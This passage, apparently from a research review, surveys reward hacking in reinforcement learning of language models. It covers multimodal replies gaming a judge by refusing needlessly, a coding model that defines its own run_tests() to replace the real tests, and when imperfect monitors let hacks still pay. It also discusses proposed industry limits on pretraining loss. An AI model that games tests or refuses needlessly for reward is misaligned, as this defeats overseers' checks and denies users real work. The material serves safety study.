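The second, "answer-aware" reward gave less weight to the choice between answering and refusing, and added up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. A third version also gave points for naming things visible in the image and subtracted points for words found in neither the image description nor the reference answer.

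A separate 235B model acted as judge and supplied the true reward. The hack rate here is the share of replies that the judge labelled as gaming, such as those that refused needlessly or ignored the question. The "worse rate" is the share of replies that the judge scored lower than the same model's reply before reinforcement learning.

| Model size | Hack rate, outcome-only | Hack rate, answer-aware | Hack rate, answer-aware plus image words | Worse rate, answer-aware |
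|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Larger models did better under every reward, so shrinking the model to reduce gaming would have increased it. But under the outcome-only reward, training still lowered the quality of 54.9% of the 32B model's replies. Most of the benefit of size came below 8B, and the difference between 8B and 32B was only about three of the 320 test questions.

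Repairing the reward reduced gaming more than enlarging the model did. A 4B model with the repaired, answer-aware reward gamed slightly less than a 32B model with the outcome-only reward. Even with the repaired reward, the 32B model still had a hack rate of 11.9%, and a quarter of its replies got worse. Average quality scores can hide such declines. At 8B, the average rose by 0.01 on a ten-point scale while 41.7% of replies got worse.

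Repairing the reward can also open a new loophole. Checking for image words raised the hack rate at every size, probably because a policy can name a few objects without using them to answer the question. In a separate chart-reading task, the researchers had the 235B model check for that use instead, and the hack rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. That check is more reliable but requires running a very large model throughout training.

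The advantage of the answer-aware reward may be somewhat inflated, because that reward counted words from the reference answers and the judge saw the same answers. The study covers only one family of models, and its outcome-only reward is cruder than most developers would choose. All the runs in the table trained a rank-16 adapter with a KL penalty, so the remaining gaming occurred despite those two other limits.

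### Penalties, screening and inoculation

If developers can't repair a reward but can recognise the exploit, they can intervene during training. *Steering RL Training* compares three such interventions in Qwen3-4B, which was trained on medium and hard LeetCode problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests.

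Before training, the model attempted this in 0.09% of its answers. When trained with no intervention, it found the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the models gamed 79% of the test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. These runs trained rank-32 adapters, so they are another case in which a low-rank adapter did not prevent gaming.

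Two of the interventions rely on a monitor, which flags answers that appear to game the reward:

- A penalty subtracts points from flagged answers. The standard penalty equalled the reward for a correct solution.
- Screening discards flagged answers, so that they have no effect on the model's weights.
- Inoculation prompting needs no monitor. During training, the prompt encourages the model to exploit the tests, in the hope that it will learn to do so only when asked. Developers remove this prompt when training is over.

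With a perfect monitor, penalties brought the hack rate to about 0% and screening brought it to 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it. Screening was slightly less effective because it kept correct answers in which the model had also replaced the tests, so the behavior continued to spread.

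Real monitors make mistakes, which mainly hurt the model's coding performance. Runs with more accurate monitors tended to have better final coding performance, with correlations of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than penalties, but it was worse at preventing gaming. Hack rates rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

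The failed penalty run used a monitor with 90% accuracy, and simple arithmetic explains what went wrong. A correct solution earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5. A hack that the monitor caught therefore kept 0.5 points, while one that it missed earned 3.5. On average a hack earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

which was more than the 0.5 for an honest but incorrect answer. Training therefore favoured hacks over honest failures. If a monitor catches a share q of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 3/q to reverse this, or about 3.3 points at 90% and 4.3 at 70%. A penalty of 4 would be enough at 90%, but an honest, correct solution that the monitor flagged by mistake would then earn −0.5, less than a wrong answer.

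Accuracy alone did not determine which monitors worked. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept the hack rate at 0% in all three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the written answers, was right only about half the time. It caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, so penalties based on it gave some protection, but it also flagged so many honest answers that coding performance suffered. When the researchers used it for screening, the model learned to game the tests in two of the three runs.

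Inoculation prompting was the least reliable method. Some runs had low hack rates once the researchers removed the prompt, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced coding performance the most.

The researchers ran each set-up with three random seeds, and most runs either avoided gaming entirely or reached hack rates of 40% to 60%. With the 90%-accurate monitor, the average hack rate was 15%, which is what one run at 45% and two at zero would give. Three runs are too few to show that a set-up won't produce hack rates this high.

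Recording activations for the probe required modest extra computation. An ordinary run took about three hours on four graphics processors, while a run with recording took about three and a half hours on five and cost about $60. Collecting labelled hacks for the probe may be harder. The researchers got them from models that had already learned to hack, so this method works best against exploits that developers have seen before.

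The benchmark did not test a smaller model or a tighter rank, so it can't show how a cap would compare. A cap would have to meet a demanding standard, though, because a good monitor nearly eliminated gaming without making the model worse at its task. Fixing the bug that let programs replace the tests would have worked as well here, since the control runs without that bug also had a hack rate of about 0%.

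### Limits for whole laboratories

A similar choice arises when a limit would apply to every model a company trains. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree not to cross certain levels of capability until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for comparing companies' models by their perplexity after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct token a probability p, its loss is the average of −log p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

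On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve, and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

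The case for a limit is partly about time. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), predicts that major new capabilities will appear as OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, while current methods of auditing models become less reliable. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A shared limit would also let a cautious company slow down without falling behind its rivals.

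Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

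A company could also game the limit, itself a flawed proxy, by making its loss look worse without weakening its models. For example, a model might reserve 10% of its probability for a meaningless token that never appears in real text. This would add log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, to its loss, raising it from 0.70 to 0.81. Deleting the token would restore the original predictions.

Kaplan's remaining objection, the one most relevant to specification gaming, is that a limit covering only pretraining would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on one kind of capability could therefore increase the optimisation pressure on rewards that nobody has repaired.

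Even an honest comparison between companies would be hard, because each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 100, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 130 has a loss of 0.77, although both predict the passage equally well.

These objections count more against perplexity as the only measure than against limits in general. Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining. Kaplan also suggested tracking models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither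 OpenAI essay mentions.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree with much of the criticism but still support a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, a shared test set would be fairly easy to assemble, and an incomplete limit can be extended later. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump as soon as anyone lifted or broke the limit. They would therefore prefer to restrict progress in training methods too.

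Such a limit is meant to allow time for safety work, and nobody has measured its effect on hack rates. In the multimodal study, larger models gamed less under the same reward, which gives some reason to doubt that a limit would reduce gaming by itself. Whether it is worthwhile depends largely on whether companies use the time to improve their monitoring and repair their rewards.

### When to use a cap

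A cap is a reasonable choice when experiments show that the exploit takes more capacity or more training than the task, so that some setting blocks the exploit and still allows the task. It makes most sense where a hack does far more damage than a visible failure and developers can't yet repair the reward, perhaps because they don't know what the flaw is. The policy should also be likely to stay under the cap throughout its use. Developers still need a measure of true reward to choose the cap's strength. The capped policy should have a lower hack rate than an uncapped policy that they stopped training at the same true reward.

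A cap on capacity is a poor choice when the flaw is known and easy to fix, as with a test function that any program can overwrite. It is also a poor choice when the exploit is easier than the task, or when larger models game the reward less because they are better at the intended task. Developers who plan to train a more capable model on the same reward will have to repair it anyway, and a cap that hides the flaw until then may leave them less time to do so. A cap can still be useful for the model already in use until the reward is repaired, provided that the developers also test an uncapped copy so they can observe the exploit and see what to repair.
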